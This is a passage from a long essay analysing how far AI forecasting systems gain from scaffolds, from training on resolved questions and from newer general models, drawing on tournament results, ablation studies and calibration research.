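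The researchers deliberately made the question set hard by keeping only questions with a market price between 10% and 90%. Even so, scores above 0.25 mean that the models' forecasts were further from 50% than their knowledge justified. The trained model's remaining calibration gap of 0.128 adds at least 0.128², or about 0.016, to its Brier score. Ideal recalibration could therefore have improved its score by eight times its lead over Opus. The result does support the more modest claim that the small model was about as accurate as Opus under these conditions, at 1.1 cents per question instead of 24.

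The conditions may also have held the frontier models back. One question, with a forecast date of 11 June 2026, asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. Two of Opus's three searches returned nothing, and the filter blocked a Wikipedia article because it mentioned 18 June. Opus answered 35%, while the market was at 11%. No such meeting took place.

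In a separate run on the same question, the trained model first searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign, as if that election had not happened yet, and lowered its forecast to 8%. It then found an article from April 2026 about negotiations and raised its forecast to 75%. After noting that the talks went through mediators and that the criteria required Trump to attend in person, it submitted 20%.

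Afifi and colleagues also measured how much the market price helped the models. When the models could look it up, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215. Withholding it worsened the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and those of the trained and untrained Qwen by about 0.04. These differences are several times larger than any gain from training in the study, so for questions with an active market, looking up the price would help a forecaster much more than this training.

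### Better searches or better judgment?

A model trained to search might improve because it finds better evidence or because it makes better use of what it finds. AlphaBet, by Ye and colleagues, trains GLM-4.5-Air inside the Forecast-Dojo archive. Training improved the model's score on 230 later events from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). To separate the two explanations, the researchers saved the articles the model had found before and after training and gave both sets to several models that could not search.

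| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model forecast better with the articles found after training, so the trained model had learned to find evidence that helps other models too. But the new articles improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, while the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both had the same articles. Better searching thus accounts for about a fifth of the total improvement from 0.702 to 0.628, and better judgment accounts for the rest.

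Some of that judgment has little to do with reading evidence. Without any articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every outcome the same probability. Training improved this to 0.765, probably in large part by making the model less confident when it knew little. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had no such training, scored 0.623 with the untrained model's articles, slightly better than the 0.628 the trained model scored with its own.

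Training on several dates per event, rather than one, also helped early forecasts most. It improved scores by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

A model can also learn research by imitation. In *Forecast-Dojo*, a small Qwen model trained on the complete research runs of a larger one improved its score from 0.924 to 0.749 (lower is better). Most of this gain only brought it to the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every outcome the same probability. Its tool calls rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast, whereas Afifi and colleagues' model learned to search less, so the number of searches is a poor measure of research skill. Across the 12 general models in Forecast-Dojo, those that recorded more of the new evidence tended to improve more as an event approached (a correlation of 0.74), while the number of searches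 was more weakly correlated with improvement (0.31).

### Where does the scaffold end?

When a model searches during training, developers still build the tools, but the model learns which queries to write, which pages to open and when to stop. It learns to do some of the work that the scaffold used to do, though it can practise only what the tools allow.

An experiment by Chai and colleagues shows how closely scaffolding and training can depend on each other. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a "fold" tool, which lets the model condense its findings into notes, clear everything else from its context and continue from there. They used the rubric rewards described earlier and two algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO. The table gives Brier scores on 126 Polymarket questions, on which the market scored 0.134.

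| Training | Ordinary search agent | With the fold tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.193 |
| Examples of good research runs | – | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 0.238 | 0.147 |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 0.162 | 0.160 |

With PPO, the same kind of reward made the ordinary agent worse but produced the best model in the table when the fold tool was available. With GRPO, the tool made almost no difference. The comparison is uneven because the models with the tool had learned from examples before reinforcement learning began. The test also used few questions, all from one week, so the safest conclusion is that a training method that helps in one scaffold may not help in another.

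What a model learns in training can still be useful when it has different tools. Levy's model forecast better with simple live search tools than with the restricted ones from its training.

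## Which has added more: a scaffold, training, or a newer model?

Developers can also get better forecasts just by switching to a newer general model. Since 2024, newer models have probably added the most. In tournaments, replacing a basic scaffold with a good one has added perhaps half as much. Training has so far mostly helped cheaper models catch up with the best general ones. These comparisons are rough because they come largely from tournaments where developers chose their own models and scaffolds.

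### Halawi's system, part by part

In 2024 Halawi and colleagues published what they believed was the first automated system to come close to the accuracy of a human crowd. A language model breaks each question into sub-questions and writes search queries, which are used to find articles through two news services. GPT-3.5 rates the articles for relevance and summarises them. GPT-4 without fine-tuning then makes three forecasts from the 15 most relevant summaries, and a fine-tuned GPT-4 makes three more. The system combines the six forecasts in a trimmed mean, which gives less weight to the extremes.

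The researchers then removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed, a procedure called ablation. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) on 914 test questions.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 only | 0.182 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only | 0.183 |
| Untrained GPT-4 only | 0.186 |
| Untrained GPT-4 only, without news | 0.206 |
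| Best model outside the system, without news | 0.208 |

The full system scored 0.029 better than the best model on its own, closing about half the gap to the crowd. News search accounts for 0.020 of this improvement, fine-tuning for 0.007 and better prompts for 0.002. By the formula given earlier, confirming a difference of 0.007 takes about 700 to 1,600 questions, so the gain from fine-tuning is likely but not certain.

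These shares also depend on the order in which the parts were removed. The researchers removed fine-tuning first and then search, and never tested the fine-tuned model without news. If training mainly taught the model to use the articles, part of the 0.020 comes from combining fine-tuning with search.

The newest GPT-4 was not available for fine-tuning, so the researchers fine-tuned an older version whose knowledge ended 19 months earlier. Without news or fine-tuning, the older version scored 0.219 and the newer one 0.208. The newer model was better by about 0.011, a larger gain than fine-tuning added to the system. With news, the fine-tuned older model slightly outperformed the newer one without fine-tuning. But the newer GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 had written the training examples, so the older model may partly have learned to imitate better models.

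### When a simple bot could win

Metaculus also enters its own simple bots in its tournaments. They typically do one search and combine five forecasts from the same prompt. The table shows the best of these bots each season, excluding a variant with agentic search that came tenth in autumn 2025.

| Tournament | Model in the best simple bot | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th |
| Q4 2024 | o1-preview | 6th |
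| Q1 2025 | o1 | 1st |
| Q2 2025 | o3 | 2nd of 96 |
| Autumn 2025 | – | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 high | 18th of 173 |

After o1's win, Wilson and Bash concluded that the model mattered most and that prompts and infrastructure brought only marginal gains. But most other entrants had avoided o1 because of its cost. The result shows that a better model could add more than the scaffolds of early 2025 did, but it doesn't show how much a good scaffold would have added to o1.

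By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus' survey used a frontier model, and Metaculus concluded that scaffolds make a much larger difference when everyone does. This is partly because the choice of model explains less of the difference between bots when they all use frontier models. Scaffolds could therefore explain more of it without having become any better. Newer models may also be better at using tools, which is the explanation given in *FutureEval Spring Results*.

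The spring 2026 ranking doesn't separate the two explanations. Outside developers could switch models during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. The ten highest-ranked developers in the spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Metaculus' best simple bot used GPT-5.1, so it may have fallen behind partly because its model was older.

### Nine months of model progress

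Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in models. In autumn 2025, the five best bots built around GPT-5 beat the simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer points per question. With simple prompts, frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would take about 9 months to gain 8 points, the middle of the range, and about 6 and 12 months to gain 5 and 11 points.

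The monthly rate fits the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 came out 18 months later and scores about 16 points higher, or about 0.9 points a month.

This estimate of the scaffold's gain is probably too high, because Metaculus picked the top five bots after seeing the results, and top scores usually owe something to luck. In spring 2026, the 95% intervals for the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. With that standard error, the top five of 30 equally good bots would score about 3 points above their true level by luck alone. Real bots differ in skill, so luck probably accounts for less. Subtracting the full 3 points would leave a gain of 2 to 8 points, or about two to nine months.

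But the simple bot already searches the news and averages five forecasts, so the estimate measures how much a good scaffold improves on a basic one. The benefit over a model with no scaffold should be larger.

Mantic's gain from training, described earlier, can be put on roughly the same scale. It was 7.2 baseline points. Baseline scores use base-2 logarithms and peer scores use natural logarithms, so the gain corresponds to 7.2 × 0.69 ≈ 5 peer points.

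| Change | Gain in peer points | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4o | about 16 | covers 18 months of progress |
| A good scaffold instead of a basic one | 5 to 11 | looks only at the most successful bots |
| Training on resolved questions | about 5 | one backtest on 113 questions, with a weaker starting model |

The gains were measured on different questions and from different starting points, so they can't simply be added together. Training brought Mantic's model level with Gemini 3 Pro by adding five points, but the same training might add much less to Gemini itself. Scaffolds have a better record with frontier models, though Metaculus' *FutureEval* warns that the nine-month benefit applies "only on top of the right model".

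Later estimates of the lead disagree. In July 2026, Alexander noted that the nine-month figure was about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it was too low. In November, Alexander put general models "only about six months behind" specialised forecasting systems. Both estimates are informal, and the specialised systems may include trained models. A lead measured in months also shrinks when models improve faster. The same 8-point lead equals about nine months of progress at 0.9 points a month, but about six at 1.3.

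### More parts, worse forecasts

Enlarging a scaffold doesn't always improve its forecasts. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, a bot developer's account from November 2025, describes a test on 30 Metaculus questions. The developer's usual bot had GPT-5-mini search the web, passed the findings to a separate research step, and then averaged five forecasts. Running three searches instead of one made no detectable difference (p = 0.9), even when the searches used models from three companies.

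The developer then gave each question to GPT-5-mini in a single call with web search turned on. Its forecasts were significantly closer to the Metaculus crowd's than those from the most elaborate version of the bot. GPT-5.1 in a single call came closest.

Metaculus' experiments with optimised prompts showed that agreement with a crowd is a weak substitute for accuracy. A model that searches freely might also find the crowd's forecast, or a market price for the same event. Still, the single call plausibly did better because one model both searched and reasoned, whereas the forecasting model in the developer's pipeline received a finished report and could not follow up on it. The single call also relied on a scaffold, OpenAI's search tool. As companies build more such tools into their products, some scaffolds that developers wrote themselves become unnecessary.

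Every version made the same mistake on a question about whether the United States would implement export restrictions on AI software. The bots all counted a rule that the government had published in January 2025 and withdrawn in May, but the crowd evidently did not think it met the criteria. Adding researchers did not help, because the bots had found the rule but misjudged how Metaculus would treat it.

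Adding parts also creates more opportunities for errors. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in autumn 2025, lost 80 points on one question to a units error and about 150 by missing ten questions, according to Metaculus. Over a season of about 350 questions, the combined loss is 0.7 points per question, or about as much as models improve in three weeks. In *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026*, another developer reports dropping calibration adjustments for multiple-choice and numerical questions because they seemed to make calibration worse.

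Some complicated bots still do very well, although "simplicity beats complexity" was a theme of the developers' advice after the spring 2026 tournament. According to its developer, the winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research services in parallel, examines screenshots of the pages that will settle each question, and combines multiple runs.

It is hard to tell which parts of a scaffold help. Prize winners in autumn 2025 seemed to benefit from capping forecasts and calculating base rates, but both correlations were close to zero in Metaculus' spring survey, which compared all the bots that had answered enough questions. Checking similar questions looked useful in both seasons. In autumn, 34% of the prize winners did this and none of the others did, and in spring the correlation was 0.34. However, the spring survey counted checking prediction markets as part of the same practice, so some of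 the benefit may come from seeing a price. The strongest correlation in spring was with using a particular model, GPT-5.4 (0.42), but none of the survey's results were statistically significant.

### The o4-mini contest

The small live contest described earlier compared a fine-tuned o4-mini with Metaculus' o4-mini bot, which had no fine-tuning. It covered only two of the four possible combinations of training and scaffold, shown here with their average baseline points over 35 questions.

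| | Metaculus' simple scaffold | The developer's research teams |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained o4-mini | 4.16 | not tested |
| Trained o4-mini | not tested | 3.23 |

Filling in either empty cell would help show whether the training or the research teams lowered the score, but 35 questions would still be too few to tell. If the two bots' forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, the difference between their average scores would have a standard error of about 5 points, much more than the observed difference of 0.93. A third bot, which used untrained o4-mini at high reasoning effort, scored only 1.82. In the larger spring tournament, higher effort helped all eight models that Metaculus tested, including o4-mini, so chance probably explains much of the autumn ranking.

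### What each improvement costs

A newer model is the easiest improvement to adopt. The developer changes a setting, pays the new price and checks that the bot still works. A simple bot based on Metaculus' template takes less than an hour to set up.

The main cost of a better scaffold is extra model calls. In autumn 2025, prize winners made about 28 calls per question and other entrants about 7. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, while those in the bottom half spent $0.50. Commercial systems can cost more. In July 2026, Alexander paid the company FutureSearch $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources.

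Bots that took more engineering time have not scored much better. In autumn 2025, the correlation between time spent and score was only 0.08, and the top ten bots had taken anywhere from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work. Some effort did seem necessary, since most developers who won nothing had spent very little time, and everyone who reported at least 80 hours won a prize. Companies don't have a clear advantage either. Seven of the top ten bot makers in spring 2026 were hobbyists, and in the second quarter of 2025 hobbyists and students finished just ahead of companies, according to Metaculus.

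Training takes more preparation but can make each forecast much cheaper. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes how Mantic trained the model Inkling 2 Small to do its own research and make forecasts. On 200 numerical questions asked after the model's knowledge cutoff, it was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, for a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. Mantic then used it to make about 100,000 forecasts of 2027 revenue and earnings per share, covering every company in the S&P 500 both with and without each of 50 scenarios happening.

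About 848,000 numerical questions had resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, but only 3,900 were left for training after Mantic removed duplicates, unsuitable topics such as sports, and low-quality questions. Mantic therefore generated 45,000 more from the news. It also built its own databases of dated information, because training would have taken about nine years under the limits on outside services.

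Mantic's training also depended on the other two sources of improvement, a scaffold and newer models. To reduce the noise from single outcomes, Mantic based part of the reward on how the model's forecasts compared with those of several frontier models running in Mantic's scaffold. The low price per forecast therefore leaves out much of what went into the model, and the model's accuracy isn't due to training on resolved questions alone.

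Whether training saves money depends on the number of forecasts:

break-even number = cost of training / saving per forecast.

Levy spent about $5,000 on training, and Afifi and colleagues' trained model cost about 23 cents less per question than Claude Opus 4.5. At those figures, the savings would cover the cost of training after about 22,000 forecasts, excluding salaries. An organisation with a few hundred questions a year would do better to pay for a frontier model, while one that needs 100,000 forecasts could save a lot by training a smaller model.

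### What lasts when a better model appears

A bot that stays on an old model soon falls behind. Wilson and Bash report that Metaculus' GPT-4o bot ranked fourth in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the fourth quarter, and 44th, second to last, in the first quarter of 2025. Other bots had moved to better models, while its own knowledge was becoming outdated.

Much of a scaffold can be reused with a new model. Search tools, question parsing and error checks remain useful, but developers need to retest prompts and recalibration. Bridgewater's fixed correction, for example, improved o3's forecasts but made GPT-5.1's worse.

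Trained weights don't carry over to a different model, so developers have to repeat the training. They can reuse their software and archives, but they can reuse a question only if it resolved after the new model's knowledge cutoff. Mantic's two posts, eight months apart, describe training different models. A trained model can still be worth keeping if it is much cheaper than its successors or makes different mistakes from the other models in an ensemble.

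### What a fair experiment would cross

A fair experiment would vary the model, the scaffold, the training and the information separately. Two versions of each give 16 combinations, all of which should answer the same questions.

| Factor | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | older | newer |
| Scaffold | one prompt and one forecast | the full system, tuned separately for each model |
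| Training | none | training on resolved questions |
| Information | question text only | the same saved articles for every version |

Giving every version the same saved articles would prevent better search from being mistaken for better judgment. A second experiment could then let each version do its own research. The untrained versions' forecasts should also be adjusted with the best available recalibration method, so that the measured benefit of training excludes any improvement a simple formula could provide.

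Researchers could test all 16 combinations on the same questions and measure the average effect of training by comparing the eight trained versions with the eight untrained ones. It is harder to find out whether training helps a newer model less than an older one, because that means comparing two gains, each measured with noise. If detecting a Brier difference of 0.01 takes 800 questions, detecting a difference of that size between two gains would take about 1,600.

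Researchers could run such an experiment on open-weight models now. To run it on the strongest closed models, they would need a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to make those models available for training.

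## Is forecasting skill already in the model, or does training put it there?

General models now forecast about as well as professionals, and training on a few thousand resolved questions can bring a weaker model close to the best general models. Three possible explanations of where the skill comes from lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What the untrained model has | What tests should show |
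|---|---|---|
| Latent skill | It can already turn evidence into accurate probabilities, if a scaffold supplies the news and combines its answers | Averaging and recalibrating its forecasts help as much as training |
| Missing discipline | It has the knowledge, but misjudges how confident to be, how much each piece of evidence counts or when to stop searching | A few thousand examples improve discrimination, even when the evidence stays the same, and no formula fully replaces them |
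| New ability | It lacks some part of the skill | The trained model succeeds where many attempts by the untrained one fail, and the gain carries over to new kinds of questions |

The answer may depend on the model. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach three small models artificial tasks that combine simple steps. Some versions could carry out every step but did not learn to combine them, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal after some direct instruction in combining the steps. This is less of a problem in forecasting, because a slightly better probability always earns a slightly better reward.

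### Skilled forecasters without known forecasting training

The best argument that forecasting skill is already in the model is how well general-purpose models forecast. The best bots match professional forecasters, and most successful bot makers build on general-purpose frontier models. In the Thinking Machines post, Mantic says that, to its knowledge, nobody has explicitly trained models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 for forecasting.

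Outsiders cannot confirm this, because AI companies rarely disclose whether their training included forecasting questions. xAI and Google DeepMind enter systems in ForecastBench, so at least some developers of frontier models work on forecasting. Torchcast, whose three systems led the benchmark's preliminary ranking in July 2026, told the Forecasting Research Institute that it combines commercial models with models it trained for forecasting.

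Models that do better on other tests also forecast better, as we would expect if forecasting skill comes with general ability. For models available in 2024, Karger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between accuracy on ForecastBench and scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

On real questions, newer models may do better just because they know more recent news. Simulated worlds remove this advantage. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave models a report on the first 60 turns of a strategy game and asked about later turns, such as whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities. Across about 30 models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which also uses simulated worlds, found a rank correlation of about 0.80 with another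 general index, but across only 11 models.

These figures are similar to the correlations between other AI tests. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between those from different categories. Forecasting therefore seems about as closely tied to general ability as other skills are.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) splits Brier scores into their components, and the more accurate models were generally better at both calibration (stating their confidence accurately) and discrimination (separating events that happen from those that don't). GPT-5 had a slightly larger calibration error than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.018 against 0.015), but it was clearly better at discrimination (0.076 against 0.067).

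None of this shows that pre-training alone produces the skill. AI companies also train their models on mathematics, programming and other tasks, and the careful reasoning that models learn from those tasks may help them forecast.

### When knowledge does not reach the forecast

More capable models do not always forecast better. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as new cases in an epidemic. The models gave a range of values instead of one probability. The researchers scored each range with a rule that in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold.

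On simulated epidemics in which growth accelerated and then collapsed, more capable models made worse forecasts (a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy). When growth before the collapse was steady, more capable models made better forecasts (+0.61). In the accelerating case, the capable models recognised the trend and extended it too confidently, so the top of their forecast range was far above the outcome. The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation.

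When asked directly about the historical hyperinflations, models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases, but telling them which country's prices they were forecasting did not remove the pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazil's prices, yet it still followed the trend and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high. This fits the explanation that the model lacked discipline, because it had the relevant knowledge and did not act on it. With COVID-19, naming the country and the start date made the more capable models better forecasters again, as expected if the skill is latent.

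Yes-or-no questions can hide this weakness. When the researchers converted the same ranges into probabilities of crossing a single threshold, the more capable models did better than the less capable ones. The tournaments and benchmarks that show models matching professionals rely heavily on yes-or-no questions.

### Calibration before and after later training

Models may learn some of this discipline in pre-training and lose it later. Pre-training scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next piece of text. This scoring rule is strictly proper, so it rewards accurate confidence. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed that the pre-trained model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy. The later training that made the model a more useful assistant also made this match considerably worse.

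Merrill and colleagues found a similar effect by comparing the versions of Llama 3.1 that Meta released from before and after its later training. On simulated epidemics that collapsed, the later training increased the forecast error at least tenfold for 41% of the series with the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% with the 405-billion-parameter model. It had no such effect on series that grew steadily without collapsing.

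Neither result comes from ordinary judgmental questions, and later training does not seem to cause the same bias everywhere. Bridgewater's system was too cautious, while the Llama models followed a trend too confidently. Still, fine-tuning on resolved questions may partly restore calibration that later training damaged. The small model that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned even returns to something like the pre-training format. Its forecast is the probability it gives to "yes" as the next word, divided by the total probability for "yes" and "no", rather than a percentage it writes out.

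### Does reinforcement learning add ability or sharpen it?

Researchers have debated the same question about mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. They often test it by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If the untrained model can solve a problem when given that many attempts, training has only made an existing ability more reliable.

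Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their untrained versions when given one attempt, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, extended the range of problems the model could solve. This is relevant to Halawi and colleagues' experiment because newer models wrote its training examples.

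Later work has mostly supported this view. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the ones they started from. Problems that the untrained model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained model's score. The rest of the gain came from finishing within the length limit and answering correctly more often. When Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5% held up.

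A scaffold can replace some of this training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer from a model that hasn't had this training, and tends to keep versions to which the model assigns high probability. The method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the kinds of problems used in training, and sometimes beat it on others.

But training can go further under some conditions. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created a family of programming puzzles that a small Qwen model never solved in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. The model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, before it suddenly learned the method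 and went on to solve the whole family.

Experiments with search agents are closer to forecasting. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 200 questions and tested it on others, including some that require one search to build on another, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved five that the untrained one did not and failed on one that the untrained one solved. Chance could easily produce a split of five to one (p = 0.22).

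Zhai and colleagues also trained a model to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions. Reinforcement learning did better than imitation on nine test questions and worse on one, which is less likely to be luck (p = 0.02). Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from better use of the information found, not better searches. The AlphaBet experiment described earlier gave the same result for forecasting.

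The two sides are partly describing different situations. When a model already succeeds at a task occasionally, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens that existing skill. It can add new ability when training runs long enough and rewards partial progress, or when a task takes many dependent steps. Most published forecasting experiments resemble the first situation, because they use a few thousand questions and start from models that already sometimes give sensible forecasts.

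### Can many untrained forecasts match a trained one?

The test with many attempts does not work for probabilities. Suppose an untrained model answers 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in four runs. Whatever happens, one of these forecasts will have an excellent Brier score of 0.04, even though the four together give no indication of whether the event will happen. A fair test has to combine the runs before anyone knows the outcome.

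Yuan and colleagues come closest to such a test in the experiment described earlier. All the methods in the table start from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The fine-tuned model does not search, so it can improve a forecast only by using what GPT-5.1 has already produced.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Fixed recalibration | +1.7% |
| Fine-tuned model reads forecasts on related questions, without the reasoning | −2.7% |
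| GPT-5.1 reads forecasts on related questions, with the reasoning | −5.8% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% |
| Fine-tuned model reads ten runs on the same question, with the reasoning | −8.9% |
| Fine-tuned model reads forecasts on related questions, with the reasoning | −9.3% |

Recalibration does not reproduce the gain from training, and a better formula than the fixed one would probably not have helped much. The fine-tuned model that was given no reasoning could still learn to recalibrate forecasts, with different corrections for different types of question, but it gained only 2.7%. Adding the reasoning improved the result significantly (p = 0.0002). The model had therefore learned to judge the arguments behind a forecast, which improves discrimination, as the missing-discipline explanation predicts.

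Latent skill also explains a large part of the gain, since the plain average needs no training and achieves about 70% of the improvement. When the fine-tuned model read ten runs on the same question, its Brier score was about 0.0035 better than the plain average's. That lead could be luck, and by the formula given earlier, confirming it would take about 2,700 questions, even if the forecasts rarely differed by much. The fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-5.1 reading the same material could also be luck (p = 0.17).

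### What can ten thousand outcomes teach?

The amount of training data also limits what a model can learn from it. A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, so the outcomes of Mantic's 10,000 training questions contain at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of plain text. The outcomes of the 2,113 questions that Afifi and colleagues used come to about 45 words. Either amount is far too little to teach a model how parliaments, central banks or armies behave. The model must either have learned this in pre-training or find it in the research.

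A lesson as short as "official deadlines often slip" could improve hundreds of forecasts, so a small training set is enough to teach discipline. A small training set does not rule out new ability either, since Sun and colleagues needed only 742 training puzzles to teach one, though each puzzle gave detailed feedback.

Mantic's result is the best evidence that training adds something general models lack. After training, a weaker model reached frontier level using the same research as the other models, so better information cannot explain the gain. The trained model also made different mistakes from the others. If training had only drawn out a skill that all models share, its forecasts should have become more like theirs. However, the different mistakes could also come from its different pre-training or from the possible bias towards low probabilities mentioned earlier.

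Evidence that the gains carry over is mixed. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on general knowledge tests, but training on open-ended news questions alone did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions. In live contests, Levy's model won some prize money, while the fine-tuned o4-mini did no better than the original. In programming, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks, but did poorly when a problem called for a different kind of solution.

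### Which explanation fits which part of the skill?

Models' ability to understand events and draw basic conclusions from the news is best explained as skill they already have. Strong general models do this well without any known forecasting training, and training on a few thousand outcomes could not have taught it. The gains from averaging a model's forecasts are also consistent with latent skill, because averaging uses only what the model already produces.

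Poor calibration and poor weighing of evidence seem to come from a lack of discipline. Models can describe the risk that a trend will break and then make a forecast that doesn't account for it, and training improves their judgment even when the evidence stays the same. GPT-5.6 Terra's results in the AlphaBet experiment suggest that general models are acquiring this discipline too. Deciding when to stop searching is probably also a matter of discipline, but the evidence is thin, since one trained model learned to search less and another learned to search more.

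The idea that training gives models new forecasting ability has the least support. It is most plausible for long research tasks, where each search depends on the last and a weak model may never complete the whole sequence by itself. Reinforcement learning has produced new abilities in puzzles and possibly in search agents. But no published experiment shows a model trained to forecast succeeding on a kind of question where strong general models repeatedly fail when given the same evidence.

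## What does this mean for strategic decisions made with AI?

A more accurate forecast helps an organisation only if it leads to a better decision. Suppose a manufacturer depends on one supplier. A contract with a second supplier would cost $10 million and would prevent a halt in production, which would lose the company $100 million. The contract is worth its price if

probability of a halt > 10 / 100 = 10%.

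Moving a forecast from 7% to 13% therefore changes the decision. If 13% is the true chance, the company pays $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $13 million, so the better forecast is worth $3 million. The company would sign the contract at either 60% or 67%, so moving between those forecasts doesn't affect the decision. Yet if the new forecast is right in both cases, the move to 67% improves the expected Brier score more, by 0.07² = 0.0049 compared with 0.06² = 0.0036 for the move to 13%.

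The Brier score measures a forecast's usefulness averaged over users with different thresholds for acting. Suppose someone should act when the probability of an event is above t, and the loss that acting would prevent is 1. Acting needlessly then wastes t, and failing to act before the event loses 1 − t more than acting would have. Everyone with a threshold below the forecast f acts. Averaged evenly over thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss from wrong decisions is (1 − f)² / 2 if the event happens and f² / 2 if it doesn't, which is half the Brier score. A company whose thresholds are all near 10% may need a different forecaster from the one that tops a benchmark. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which combines model predictions with other forecasts, warns that its improvements concern accuracy, "not downstream decision quality".

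Very different improvements can also produce the same average. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) note that a Brier improvement of 0.010 could mean a 10-point advantage on every question or a 50-point advantage on one question in 25. The 50-point advantage is more likely to change a decision.

### Where good forecasters misread people

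Good Judgment says that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations, emerging risks and problems with little data, which benchmarks rarely cover. Liptay and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch tested how a strong general model handles questions closer to these. They wrote 1,417 questions about events in late 2025 and saved millions of web pages from before the forecast date for agents to search. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best general agent, with a Brier score of 0.130 on the questions that all the systems answered. A more elaborate system that the researchers built had a better score of 0.119.

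Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts, chosen because they were the least accurate or because the elaborate system had done much better. They found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. The agent often misjudged what political and business leaders wanted, or whether they would do what they had announced.

One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new national strike before the end of 2025. They were already on a two-week warning strike, and their union's president said the next one would be "total". The Opus agent gave a new strike a 72% chance. But the president had also said the union would meet again before deciding, and negotiators had made progress on five of its seven demands. The elaborate system treated the threat as bargaining and gave 30%. The union suspended its strike and later signed an agreement.

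The other case was a Brazilian recycling bill that had stalled all year. The Opus agent gave it a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of December, while the elaborate system gave it 70%. The agent's analysis did not cover why the government might want the bill at that point, although Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit, COP30. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

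The 24 errors do not show how often such mistakes occur, because the experts saw only some of the agent's worst forecasts and did not look for accurate forecasts based on bad reasoning. But the elaborate system avoided both mistakes without knowing the outcomes, so they were not just bad luck. They are also the kind of mistake that matters most to someone negotiating with a rival.

### What will happen if we do this?

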